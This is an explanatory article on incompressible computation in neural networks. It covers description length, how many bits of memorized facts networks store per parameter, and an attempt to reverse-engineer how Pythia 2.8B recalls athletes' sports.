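# Incompressible computation in neural networks: memorized facts, lookup tables and interference

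## What it means for a computation to have no short description

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, measures the error, and changes each weight slightly to reduce it. Nobody writes the resulting program by hand, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the inside of trained networks to try to work out how the weights produce the behaviour. They mostly look for a short explanation, such as a rule or a circuit with a few parts.

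Some computations may have no short description. Suppose a network has memorized the birthdays of a million strangers. No rule predicts the dates from the names, so any complete description of what the network computes has to include all million dates. Memorized arbitrary facts are one of the two main candidates for computation with no short description. The other is interference, the cross-talk that arises when a network represents more properties of its input in a layer than the layer has dimensions.

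### Weights, layers, features and superposition

In the simplest design, a network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function, most commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With that function, the whole network describes a surface made of flat pieces joined together (Freeborn, 2026, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*), and the weights determine where the pieces lie.

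Language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps one vector for each. Attention layers move information between the tokens. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms each token's vector separately. One matrix maps the vector to a hidden layer of neurons, a nonlinear function acts there, and another matrix maps the result back. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research that places a language model's factual knowledge in its MLP layers. Each fact pairs a key, such as the vector for a country's name, with a value, such as the vector for its capital. A lookup table is a list that pairs inputs with outputs, with no rule connecting the pairs.

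A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its vectors. One direction might represent "this text is in French" and another "this name belongs to an athlete". A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition means representing more features than the layer has dimensions, along directions that overlap.

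Representing more features than a layer has dimensions causes interference. Take three features in a two-dimensional layer, with directions 120 degrees apart. The network reads off a feature by projecting the layer's vector onto that feature's direction. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are −½. A nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero removes these errors. But when the first two features are both present at strength 1, each lowers the other's reading to ½. So the scheme works well as long as features rarely occur together.

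### Description length

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to state it exactly in an agreed language. Kolmogorov complexity is the theoretical version of this measure: the length of the shortest program that prints the object and halts. A string of a million ones has very low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line loop prints it. The first million binary digits of π look patternless, but a short program prints them too. The choice of programming language hardly matters for large objects, because a program written in one language can run in another if an interpreter is added to it. The shortest programs in the two languages therefore differ in length by no more than the length of an interpreter.

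An object is incompressible when it has no description much shorter than a plain listing of the object. Nearly all objects are incompressible, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard counting argument. There are 2^n strings of *n* bits, but at most 2^(n−c) programs of length *n−c* or less (in a language where no program forms the beginning of another). So at most one string in 2^c can be shortened by *c* bits or more, which for 20 bits is fewer than one in a million.

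Showing that a particular string belongs to this majority is much harder. No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general, as Rao (2025) notes in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Finding a short program proves that an object is compressible, but failing to find one does little to show that none exists. Claims about incompressible computation therefore rely heavily on data that researchers generated at random, because they know they put no pattern in it.

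Real data contain both patterns and accidents, and the principle of minimum description length accounts for both. It scores a hypothesis *H* about some data *D* by the total L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to state whatever the hypothesis leaves open. Suppose that 9,500 of 10,000 English nouns form their plural by adding "s". Stating that rule takes very few bits, identifying the 500 exceptions takes about 2,900, and spelling out their irregular plurals takes some more. The total is far smaller than the number of bits needed to list all 10,000 plurals. Freeborn uses this measure to define memorization as the limit of zero genuine compression. The description a memorizing system needs grows with the number of examples, however simple or complicated the regularities behind them are.

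### Counting tables against weights

How large must a network be to hold a table of arbitrary facts? Garcia and colleagues give a lower bound that holds for any architecture. Take a network with *W* parameters of *b* bits each. The parameters have at most 2^(bW) different settings, so the network can realize at most that many different input-output behaviours. Now fix *K* keys and let each of them have any of *V* possible answers, independently of the rest. That allows V^K different tables. An architecture that can store every one of them needs at least as many settings as there are tables:

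2^(bW) ≥ V^K, and therefore bW ≥ K log₂ V.

Specifying one of 1,000 possible answers takes log₂ 1,000, or 9.97, bits, so the weights must hold about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to store one million such facts. This requires at least 620,000 parameters with 16-bit weights, and several times more in practice, because trained networks store far fewer than 16 bits in each parameter.

The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to store every possible table, but some individual tables have short descriptions. If every answer is "Paris", one line describes the whole table. Such tables are rare, by the same counting argument as for strings. A table filled in at random takes 10 million bits to write out, and the chance that it has a description at least 20 bits shorter is less than one in a million. A table can be compressed more if some answers are more common than others. If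 half the keys share a single answer and the other half are spread evenly over the remaining 999, the table needs about 6 bits per fact instead of 10. That saving comes from knowing how common each answer is, and the remaining 6 bits are as hard to compress as the original 10.

The same counting argument limits explanations. Rao points out that at most 2^(k+1) − 1 programs are *k* bits or shorter, so explanations that short can specify at most that many functions. If explanations are limited to 5 million bits, nearly all of the million-fact tables have no exact explanation. This is true however ingenious the explainer is and whatever language the explanations are written in, as long as the language was fixed before anyone saw the table.

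A network's weights describe what it computes, but they usually take more bits than necessary. Shuffling the neurons of an MLP layer, along with the matching rows and columns of its matrices, leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000! such orderings, so about 8,500 bits of its weights record only the order of the neurons. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) considers transformers that apply one block repeatedly and have fixed-precision weights. It shows that the minimum total size of the weights needed to compute a function approaches the function's Kolmogorov complexity divided by the logarithm of that complexity. The theorem describes the best possible weights for this architecture, not the weights that training finds, which certainly contain redundancy. The amount of arbitrary information left after removing that redundancy is what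 matters for explanation.

### The argument for a ceiling

The fidelity of an explanation is how closely it reproduces what the network does when someone uses it in the network's place. The argument for a limit on fidelity runs:

1. Some of what a trained network computes is arbitrary.
2. Arbitrary things cannot be shortened.
3. An explanation must be shorter than the thing it explains.
4. So fidelity has a ceiling, a level that no explanation of a given length can exceed.

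Google DeepMind's interpretability team made an argument of this kind after only partly succeeding in reverse-engineering how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. The team defines pure memorization as a task in which earlier examples don't help with new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers barely helps in guessing Donovan Mitchell's team. The team argues that in such a task the values inside the network cannot represent general properties relevant to the answer, because no such properties exist. Each neuron is just a lookup table (3 for one athlete, 1 for another), and training finds a set of these tables that add up to the right output. The only complete interpretation left is to write out the whole table. This conclusion is narrower than step 4, because it rules out only explanations that consist of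 a circuit of individually meaningful steps. The team leaves other styles of explanation open.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim and a matter of degree. Few real-world facts are purely arbitrary. Google DeepMind acknowledges that many lookup tasks, such as forming English plurals, are "memorisation with rules of thumb", and that an athlete's name may hint at a background that correlates with some sports. Facts that are arbitrary individually can also predict each other, and storing them together then takes less space than storing them separately. Freeborn interprets the experimental literature as agreeing that successful networks devote only a small share of their capacity to direct memorization, but this is a summary of other people's results and gives no figure for the share.

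Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue instead that some tasks can't be reduced to a few rules. Three rules in order of priority are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe. Go, they argue, has a long tail of rules, so any small set of them leaves out a lot of information. The everyday world is even harder to compress because so much of it consists of peculiarities, such as that balloons are rubber or foil, that clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. These facts can't be derived from a principle, and a system that performs like a human needs a great many of them. Lillicrap and Kording had less evidence about actual networks, but they reported that image classifiers would not readily shrink below about 100,000 free parameters. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) cites a finding that suggests greater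 compressibility, that as many as 95% of a model's weights could be guessed from the other 5%. Both figures concern the weights of old vision models, and a network with highly redundant weights can still contain a large incompressible core.

Premise 3 has good support as a claim about understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) holds that good scientific explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, who ties understanding to how much a thinker can reconstruct from how little stored information. But everyone understands a telephone directory, even though it can't be summarized. The length of a description also depends on what the reader already has. A table of capital cities has considerable Kolmogorov complexity, but almost none given an atlas, because the description only has to refer the reader to the atlas and list the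 exceptions, such as twelve capitals that the network gets wrong. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats the complexity of an explanation as relative to the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and computing power. Premise 3 can therefore hold but matter little for true facts that are recorded somewhere. Random strings and a network's idiosyncratic errors are harder to describe briefly because the reader has no such record to consult.

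A program shorter than the shortest exact program for a function must compute a different function, so it goes wrong on at least one input. This part of Rao's theorem is secure, but it doesn't show that the error is large or that the input ever comes up. Rao extends the claim to average error, but a short explanation can have zero average error if all its mistakes fall on inputs that never occur. The highest fidelity a short explanation can reach might be 99.99% or 60%, depending on how much fidelity is lost as explanations of that network get shorter.

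### Where "arbitrary" needs splitting

Premise 2 is true of random strings almost by definition. It may not be true of a whole computation, because a computation that involves something arbitrary may also have regular parts.

In a lookup table, the contents are the pairs, and the mechanism is how the network stores and retrieves them. The code for a hash table, a standard way of storing key-value pairs, takes about a page, whether the table holds ten entries or ten million. Someone who has read the code can understand completely how the lookup works without knowing any of the entries. Lillicrap and Kording propose the same division for brains. If the whole has no compact description, they suggest separating it into compact principles and incompressible data, in the hope of understanding how the principles act on the data. Whether trained networks divide so cleanly is unclear, because a programmer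 designs a hash table to have a simple mechanism, while nothing in training requires one. Google DeepMind considers the possibility that a memorizing network adds up many weak, uncorrelated guesses. The team worries that when one hypothesis of this sort fails, there are always similar ones to try, often harder to refute.

Two or three numbers can describe interference on average, but not its exact value on a particular input. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and its feature directions are random. The overlap between any two directions then has average 0 and typical size 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. If 50 other features are present at strength 1, their combined interference on a given reading has typical size √(50/1,000), or about 0.22. Calculating the exact interference on a particular input requires the actual directions of the features present.

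Lillicrap and Kording discuss the parallel with a gas, whose molecules nobody could list but whose temperature and pressure predict a great deal. They doubt that this is a good model for brains, because gas molecules are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry a lifelong history. The same doubt applies to networks. Statistics can replace exact values only when the resulting errors are structureless, meaning that they have no pattern that an explanation could use or that the network relies on.

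The exact overlaps between feature directions can also be compressed. Ten thousand features in a 500-dimensional layer have about 50 million pairwise overlaps, but all of them can be computed from the 5 million coordinates of the feature directions, so a list of overlaps is about ten times longer than necessary. Whether the coordinates can be compressed further depends on how training placed the features.

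### The training recipe

A blunter objection to premise 2 is that a computer produced the weights by running a program. The training data, the training code and the random seed (the number that starts off the pseudorandom choices) together describe the weights exactly, provided the hardware performs its arithmetic in a repeatable order. This description can be very short. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned from the rules of the game and self-play, with no human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are both simple to state, so AlphaZero's millions of weights have low Kolmogorov complexity, which makes them highly compressible on the strict definition.

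Yet the recipe does not explain how the weights work. Lillicrap and Kording observe that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that learns to recognize objects, and that people who understand every line still cannot say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. Getting a prediction from the recipe requires running the training, which produces the same weights we wanted to understand. Gauderis and colleagues ask that an explanation match the model's internal steps, component by component, in terms a human can interpret, but the recipe does not describe those steps.

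A limit on computing time turns this complaint into a definition. Finzi and colleagues count only programs that run within a fixed time, and choose the one that minimizes its own length plus the bits still needed to encode the data. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) writes the minimum as

MDL_T(D) = min { ℓ(P) + E[−log₂ p_P(D)] },

where *P* ranges over the programs that meet the time limit *T*, ℓ(P) is the length of the program, and the last term is the expected cost of encoding the data with the probabilities that the program assigns. The length of the winning program, which Finzi and colleagues call epiplexity, measures structure. The remaining term measures what looks random to an observer with that much computing time. A good pseudorandom generator shows why the limit matters: its output has a short exact description, namely the generator and its seed, but no observer without the seed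 can exploit it in a feasible amount of time. If an explanation may use no more computation than the network itself uses to produce an answer, retraining from scratch is far over the budget.

The recipe doesn't shorten the description of a memorized table, because the training data contain the table. A million random facts take up 10 million bits in the weights and just as many in the data file. But the recipe can shorten the description of interference. If the training data come from a simple rule, a few lines of code and a seed determine the exact cross-talk, so the claim that it has no short description is, strictly speaking, false. It may still be true that it has no short description that anyone could use without training the network again.

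## How many bits networks store: random strings and obscure facts

Trained networks need more bits of weights to store arbitrary facts than the minimum that the counting argument gives. Several groups have measured how many more by generating data with no pattern, training networks of various sizes on it, and working out how many bits each network retains.

### Random sequences

A language model may predict a sentence well because it has stored that sentence or because it has learned enough English to guess it. *How much can language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2026) separates the two by defining unintended memorization as the information a model contains about a specific dataset, and generalization as the information it contains about the process that generated the data. Suppose someone who knows this process perfectly needs 100 bits to encode a sentence, but only 30 if they can also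 use the trained model. The model then contains 70 bits of unintended memorization about that sentence.

Nobody knows the exact process behind English text, so this subtraction is hard to carry out on real data. Random data avoid the problem. If a random number generator picks every token from a vocabulary of *V* tokens with equal chances, there is nothing general to learn, and any success at prediction comes from memorization. Encoding a token without the model takes log₂ V bits. Encoding it with the model's help takes −log₂ p bits, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The amount stored is the total saving over all tokens in the training data:

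M = Σ (log₂ V + log₂ p).

With a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, each random token takes 10 bits to encode. If a model gives the correct token a probability of ¼, encoding it needs only 2 bits, so the model has stored the other 8. Uniform guessing scores zero, and a model that gives the correct token a probability below 1/1,024 scores below zero.

A network can memorize nearly all of a small random dataset, so *M* at first grows in step with the dataset's size. Past a certain size, *M* levels off at the network's capacity, which Morris and colleagues estimate at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters can store about 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes.

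Once they are full, networks trained on data with real structure behave differently from those trained on random strings. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, and found that unintended memorization rises until capacity runs out, then falls as the models begin to generalize. So a model trained on more text than it can store seems to retain fewer individual details and learn more general patterns. Production models are trained on far more text than they could store, so 3.6 bits per parameter is closer to an upper limit on their arbitrary content than to an estimate of it.

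### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage on data that look more like facts. They invented up to 20 million people and picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. Each biography also gives the city where the person works, but this adds no information because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and 2 pronouns. These give about 2^47.6 combinations, so describing each person takes about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. The names come from a pool of 160 million, and recording which 10 million of them occur adds about 4 bits per person. A dataset of 10 million people therefore holds about 516 million bits.

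The biographies are in English sentences, with 50 templates for each attribute and a new selection and ordering every time. A model can lower its average error considerably by learning the templates, which contain no facts about anyone. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore count only the error on the names and attributes:

R = N [log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P.

Here *N* is the number of people, *N₀* the number of possible names, *S₀* the number of possible combinations of attributes, and *P* the number of parameters. *p₁* and *p₂* are the model's average losses on a name and on a person's attributes, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A model that recalls every attribute has *p₂* = 0 and gets credit for the full 47.6 bits, while one that guesses uniformly gets none.

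GPT-2 models of many sizes, depths and widths stored about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times. At that rate, storing the 10 million biographies would take about 258 million parameters. The wording varied during training, so the models were not storing fixed strings of text. After some further training, they could answer questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?"

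At 1,000 exposures, even models without MLP layers stored close to 2 bits per parameter. So even if models with MLP layers keep their facts mainly in those layers, other weights can store them too. An explanation of where a particular model keeps its facts therefore describes how training happened to use that model's weights, and a different architecture could store the same table elsewhere.

### Why the measurements disagree

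Part of the gap between 3.6 and 2 probably comes from the data. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English templates, recognize the same person in different wordings, and retrieve attributes in any order, and the bit count includes none of this. The amount of training also matters. When Allen-Zhu and Li cut the exposures from 1,000 to 100, storage fell from 2 bits per parameter to 1.

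Song and Ye (2026) found a much lower figure in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* A network groks when it fits its training examples early but only much later answers new examples correctly. To study how this depends on model size, Song and Ye measured how much their transformers could memorize. They adapted the measure of Morris and colleagues to examples made of four random tokens followed by a random label with 115 possible values, so each label carries about 6.8 bits. Across six model sizes, from about 5,500 to 20,700 parameters, capacity rose by 0.785 bits for each additional parameter.

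Several features of this experiment could have lowered the figure. Song and Ye used strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training and so works against large, finely tuned values. They also used dropout, which randomly removes a fifth of the signals in the MLP layers at each training step, so the network has to store labels in a form that still works without those signals. They scored the network at the end of training, even if it had stored more earlier. They present their results as what these networks achieved, not as an upper bound for the architecture, and their error bars do not cover other optimizers or wider models. The 0.785 figure is therefore a result of this way of training, and it hardly conflicts with 3.6.

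Song and Ye also measured how long memorization takes. If *f* is the fraction of a network's capacity that a random dataset would fill, the number of passes through the data needed to memorize it is roughly

T ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 f).

Filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes, and filling half takes about 3,100. The formula is only a fit to measurements, which stop at *f* = 0.51, but it suggests that filling the last part of a network's capacity takes an extremely large number of passes. When rare facts each appear only a handful of times in training, a model presumably stores far fewer bits of them than its capacity allows.

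Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, argue that previous studies trained their models too briefly and tuned the training settings too little. They generated random facts as triples, such as (Paris, capital_of, France), and looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize all of them. For each dataset, they searched systematically for good training settings and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact. Across eleven datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the required width grew only as the logarithm of the number of facts. The number of parameters in the attention and MLP layers grows as the square of the width, and therefore grew as the square of that logarithm. Taken at face value, this means that doubling the facts would require hardly any new weights, whereas storing a fixed number of bits per parameter would require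 about twice as many weights.

The counting argument rules out that reading. A one-layer model of this design with width 32 has 12,768 parameters outside its embedding table (the list of vectors, one per token, that the model starts from). At 16 bits each, these parameters hold at most about 204,000 bits, but 50,000 facts with 1,000 possible answers each contain about 500,000 bits. The embedding table would have to hold more than half of this information, and its share would approach 100% as the number of facts grew. Basareh and colleagues count the embedding table separately, and in their experiments it grows with the number of facts because more facts come with more entities. Their finding is about how wide the network must be, and total storage must still grow at least in proportion to the number of facts.

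Kajitsuka and Sato (2025) prove that a transformer can memorize *N* facts with roughly √N parameters. But √N parameters can hold *N* arbitrary yes-or-no labels only if each parameter stores about √N bits. For a million labels, that is 1,000 bits per parameter, far more than any number format used in neural networks provides.

The complaint about under-training is still fair, since ten times as many exposures doubled the measured capacity in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Basareh and colleagues also found that transformers of a given size could memorize more facts when some relations were symmetric (if A is married to B, then B is married to A) or when some facts followed from two others. Completely random facts therefore take the most capacity to store, and real facts should take somewhat less.

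### Weights are longer than their contents

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits. At 2 to 3.6 bits of content per parameter, the weights of a network full of random data take up several times as much space as the data. The following table gives this ratio for each measurement, assuming 16-bit parameters except where the experiment used another format.

| Measurement | Content per parameter (bits) | Length of a parameter (bits) | Bits of weights per bit of content |
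|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random sequences | 3.6 | 16 | 4.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| The same, with weights rounded to 8 bits | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| The same, with weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 4 | 5.7 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Song and Ye, random labels | 0.785 | 32 | 41 |

So a network can hold nothing but incompressible data and still have highly compressible weights. Some of the excess is unnecessary precision, since rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 halved their length without losing any of the facts. Rounding to 4 bits destroyed proportionally more content than it saved space. The arbitrary order of the neurons accounts for well under one bit per weight. Much of the rest may come from accidents of training, such as the random starting weights, but these experiments do not show where it comes from.

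An explanation of a memorizing network has to be compared with a plain list of the stored pairs, which is their shortest description. Anyone with the training data has this list, and it is four to eight times shorter than a well-trained network's weights. An explanation that is shorter than the weights may therefore do no more than copy out the list.

The list is still incomplete as a description of the network, because it leaves out what the network does with inputs that are not in the table. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, studied a task where this matters a great deal. They drew 15,145 strings of 15 letters at random and trained small transformers to distinguish these strings from all others. Listing the strings exactly takes about 58 bits per string. Recognizing them takes far less if some mistakes are acceptable. Guo and Li prove that, when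 the real strings are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, a system that accepts every real string and also accepts a fraction *q* of the others needs at least

log₂(1/q)

bits of memory per real string. Seven bits per string bring the false acceptances below 1%, and each further bit halves them.

One of the transformers had exactly one parameter per string. At about 2 bits per parameter, close to what Guo and Li measured, a network this size can accept all the real strings only if it also accepts at least a quarter of the false ones. Their theory also predicts that a network uses limited memory best by giving these false strings the same high confidence as the real ones, so that no cut-off can separate the two. The trained networks came fairly close to this pattern. The tail of their confidence scores on false strings overlapped with the scores on real strings, and they used about 12% more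 memory than the theoretical minimum for their error rates.

The list of 15,145 real strings doesn't show which false strings the network accepts. These errors depend on the particular weights, and they far outnumber the real strings. The list is enough to describe what the network has learned, but predicting its answer to an arbitrary string requires something much closer to the weights. The fidelity of an explanation therefore depends heavily on which inputs we test it on.

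### Obscure facts in production models

Experiments with random data measure how much a network can store, but to find out how many arbitrary facts a production model has stored, researchers have to ask it questions. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) introduces a test that does this, partly to estimate the sizes of models whose developers do not publish them. The idea came from a question about a hacking contest at a Chinese university, which Li and a few colleagues had asked new models for years. In May 2024, GPT-4o confirmed that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from the 2023 contest.

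Li counts a fact as incompressible if nobody could derive it from other facts or from regularities in language. He acknowledges that no fact meets this definition perfectly. For example, an institution's founding year most likely lies between 1500 and 2025, which leaves about 500 possibilities, or 9 bits, and reasoning can't narrow it down further. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from well-known to very obscure. Each subject's frequency in a large web crawl serves as a guide to its obscurity.

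GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, nearly all in the easier tiers. About 82% of its questions were in the easiest two tiers however it was prompted, presumably because a model can't write a question about a fact it hasn't stored. Li took the harder questions from outside sources. Wikidata, a public database of facts, supplied 557, on topics such as the founding years of museums, journals and bridges. Another 345 ask for a particular computer scientist's research area and one checkable detail, such as the title of a paper. Requiring the detail makes lucky guesses less likely, since there are few research areas to choose from. The remaining 97 were manual or supplementary additions.

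Li then removed questions whose answers a rule could produce, and questions about people with common names. He also removed any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. After a further check for ambiguity, 1,311 questions remained.

To turn scores into sizes, Li tested 93 models with published weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the parameter count. Each tenfold increase in size adds about the same number of percentage points, because a larger model stores rarer facts. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in size (R² = 0.910). When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of 3. For a new model, the 90% prediction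 interval extends about a factor of 3 in each direction, so a score that corresponds to a trillion parameters could come from a model with about 330 billion to 3 trillion.

The line's estimates for 97 closed models suggest that several are plausibly larger than the largest open one. Li gives these estimates as wide ranges and treats them as lower bounds for models trained to be cautious, because refusals can lower a score by tens of percentage points. The estimates are of total parameters. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number predicts factual knowledge better than the number in use (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li, whose mixture-of-experts models stored only 1.3 times less than ordinary ones while using 8.8% of their parameters at a time.

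Part of the good fit may come from how Li selected the questions, because the filter removes those where a weaker model beats a stronger one and so favours questions that track capability. Estimating size from knowledge also assumes that closed models absorb facts about as efficiently as open ones do. Allen-Zhu and Li found that efficiency varies a lot with the number of exposures and the quality of the data, so a laboratory with better data could produce a smaller model with the same score.

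Li's comparison of models over time is the most relevant result for compressibility. Other researchers have found that the model size needed for a given level of general ability halves about every 3.5 months, a trend known as the Densing Law. If facts followed the same trend, scores at a fixed model size should rise by 1.29 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models with known release dates, Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Better training methods have evidently helped models reason with fewer parameters but have done little for their recall of obscure facts, as we should expect if the facts have no shorter form. Slow progress is still possible, since the top of the interval would, by the same conversion, mean that facts per parameter double about every 14 months. But a rise would not necessarily mean that the facts had been compressed,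 because models may just be filling more of their unused capacity.

### What share of a model is arbitrary fact

Li's scores can't be converted directly into a share of the weights, because the questions are a sample and the conversion would require knowing how many facts exist at each level of obscurity. Estimates of how much there is to know differ widely. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they believe exceeds all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. This comparison rests on a rough judgement that about 20 billion words contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. Lu and colleagues (2024) estimated that memorizing all the facts in Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters. Basareh and colleagues object that this estimate comes from models that had not finished learning,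 since Lu and colleagues trained for 50 to 200 passes even though their own results kept improving up to 1,000.

Guo and Li argue that a model can devote far less memory to random facts than its parameter count suggests. One reason is that training methods discourage pure memorization, for instance by penalizing large weights. The other is that random facts must share the model's capacity with structured knowledge such as grammar and reasoning, which takes priority because it reduces the training error more. A grammatical rule helps with millions of sentences, while an obscure person's birthday helps with one or two.

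Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, to memorize either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real book numbers (ISBNs). They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The additional weights stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per parameter, about a tenth of what networks store when they learn random facts from scratch. This confirms that a parameter count can greatly overstate storage. But it is weak evidence about the original weights, because LoRA permits only a restricted kind of change, and Guo and Li attribute the low figure to that restriction. The model's previous training made it learn faster but saved no measurable space, even for the real ISBNs.

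Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with low-quality data bear more directly on competition for space. They mixed biographies with "junk" text, with seven junk tokens for every useful one. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models had stored about 0.05 bits of useful knowledge per parameter, 20 times less than without the junk. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of 2, so most of the damage came from the models' failure to distinguish useful text from junk. But the measurement counts only the useful facts, so some of the missing capacity may have gone to details of the junk, which can be as arbitrary as a birthday.

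Song and Ye found that networks may also leave capacity unused when a rule is available. They trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, like hours on a clock). Some had enough capacity to memorize every training example, yet they learned to answer new examples without any delay. A network with room for a lookup table may therefore not build one, so we can't infer how much of a model is arbitrary from its size alone.

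At 2 bits per parameter, the higher of the two rates measured on biographies, a model with 7 billion parameters would hold 14 billion bits, or 1.4 billion facts of 10 bits each. At the lower rate, 0.05 bits per parameter in the junk experiment, it would hold 350 million bits, or 35 million such facts. Even the smaller table would fill 44 megabytes, far more than anyone could read as an explanation.

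## Athletes and their sports in Pythia 2.8B: an attempt to reverse-engineer a lookup

In *Fact Finding* (December 2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. After six or seven person-months, they had essentially given up. This failure led them to argue that pure memorization leaves nothing to interpret except the lookup table itself.

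The model was Pythia 2.8B, an openly available transformer with 2.8 billion parameters and 32 layers. It was the smallest model that could do the task well. Each prompt stated that Tiger Woods plays golf, named another athlete, and stopped just before that athlete's sport. The correct continuation was always baseball, basketball or American football. The researchers chose this task because one part of a name is rarely enough to identify the sport. Many people are called Michael or Jordan, so the model has to combine the two names to recall Michael Jordan's sport.

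Google DeepMind's researchers began with several thousand athletes and kept about 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. They acknowledge that this filter probably introduced some bias. If the model had memorized nothing about 1,000 of the athletes and picked one of the three sports at random, it would be right about 333 of them, and those guesses would look like memorized facts. The 50% threshold reduces this problem but may not remove it.

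### From the whole model to five layers

The researchers first looked for the components that directly affect the answer. They ran the model on a prompt about one athlete, replaced a single component's output with its output on a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, and measured how much the scores of the two sports changed. Only a few components had much direct effect. Several were attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer, and they mostly read from the last token of the athlete's name. So the vector at that token must already contain the sport.

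The most important of these heads was head 20 in layer 16 (counting from 0). This head multiplies what it reads by a fixed matrix. Multiplying that matrix by the model's output weights for the three sports gives one direction per sport, and projecting a vector onto these directions shows which sport it encodes. The directions serve as a probe, a simple linear readout, which needs no training because it comes from the model's own weights. Google DeepMind applied the probe to earlier layers and found that it was right about 90% of the time by layer 6 and improved little after layer 8.

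The next step was to remove whatever the lookup didn't need. The first two attention layers, 0 and 1, bring the parts of the name together at its last token. The later attention layers and the text before the name mattered little for the lookup. The researchers replaced each unneeded layer's output with its average and measured how often the probe was still right.

| Version of the model | Accuracy |
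|---|---|
| Full model, on the selected athletes | 100% |
| Probe in place of everything from layer 16 on | 98% |
| Also without the text before the name, and without attention from layer 2 on | 94% |
| Also stopping after layer 6 | 85% |
| Also without the MLP in layer 1 | 81% |

For athletes whose names consist of two tokens, the input to layer 2 is close to the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the last name. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6, which have about 50,000 neurons in total, turn this sum into the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set. Random guessing among three equally common sports would be right 33% of the time.

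The work does give a successful short explanation, in which the model gathers the name, looks it up in the early MLPs, and reads off the sport later. But the full model is right about all the selected athletes, so even a perfect account of the five layers would match its answers only 86% of the time. The cut after layer 6 was also a judgement call. Google DeepMind says almost any layer from 4 to 15 would have worked, because accuracy rises gradually as more layers are included.

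Later work places recall in roughly the same part of another model, though the evidence is thin. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri et al., 2025) compares 30 factual questions with 30 reasoning problems in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. It reports that layers 0 to 6 mostly handle recall, but the layers that consistently favoured recall across subsets of the data range from 3 to 25, and layers 1 and 2 consistently favoured reasoning. Disabling the recall components reduced factual accuracy by about 15%, which on 30 questions is four or five answers. The model kept most of its recall, so either other components hold the same facts or the method missed the components that matter.

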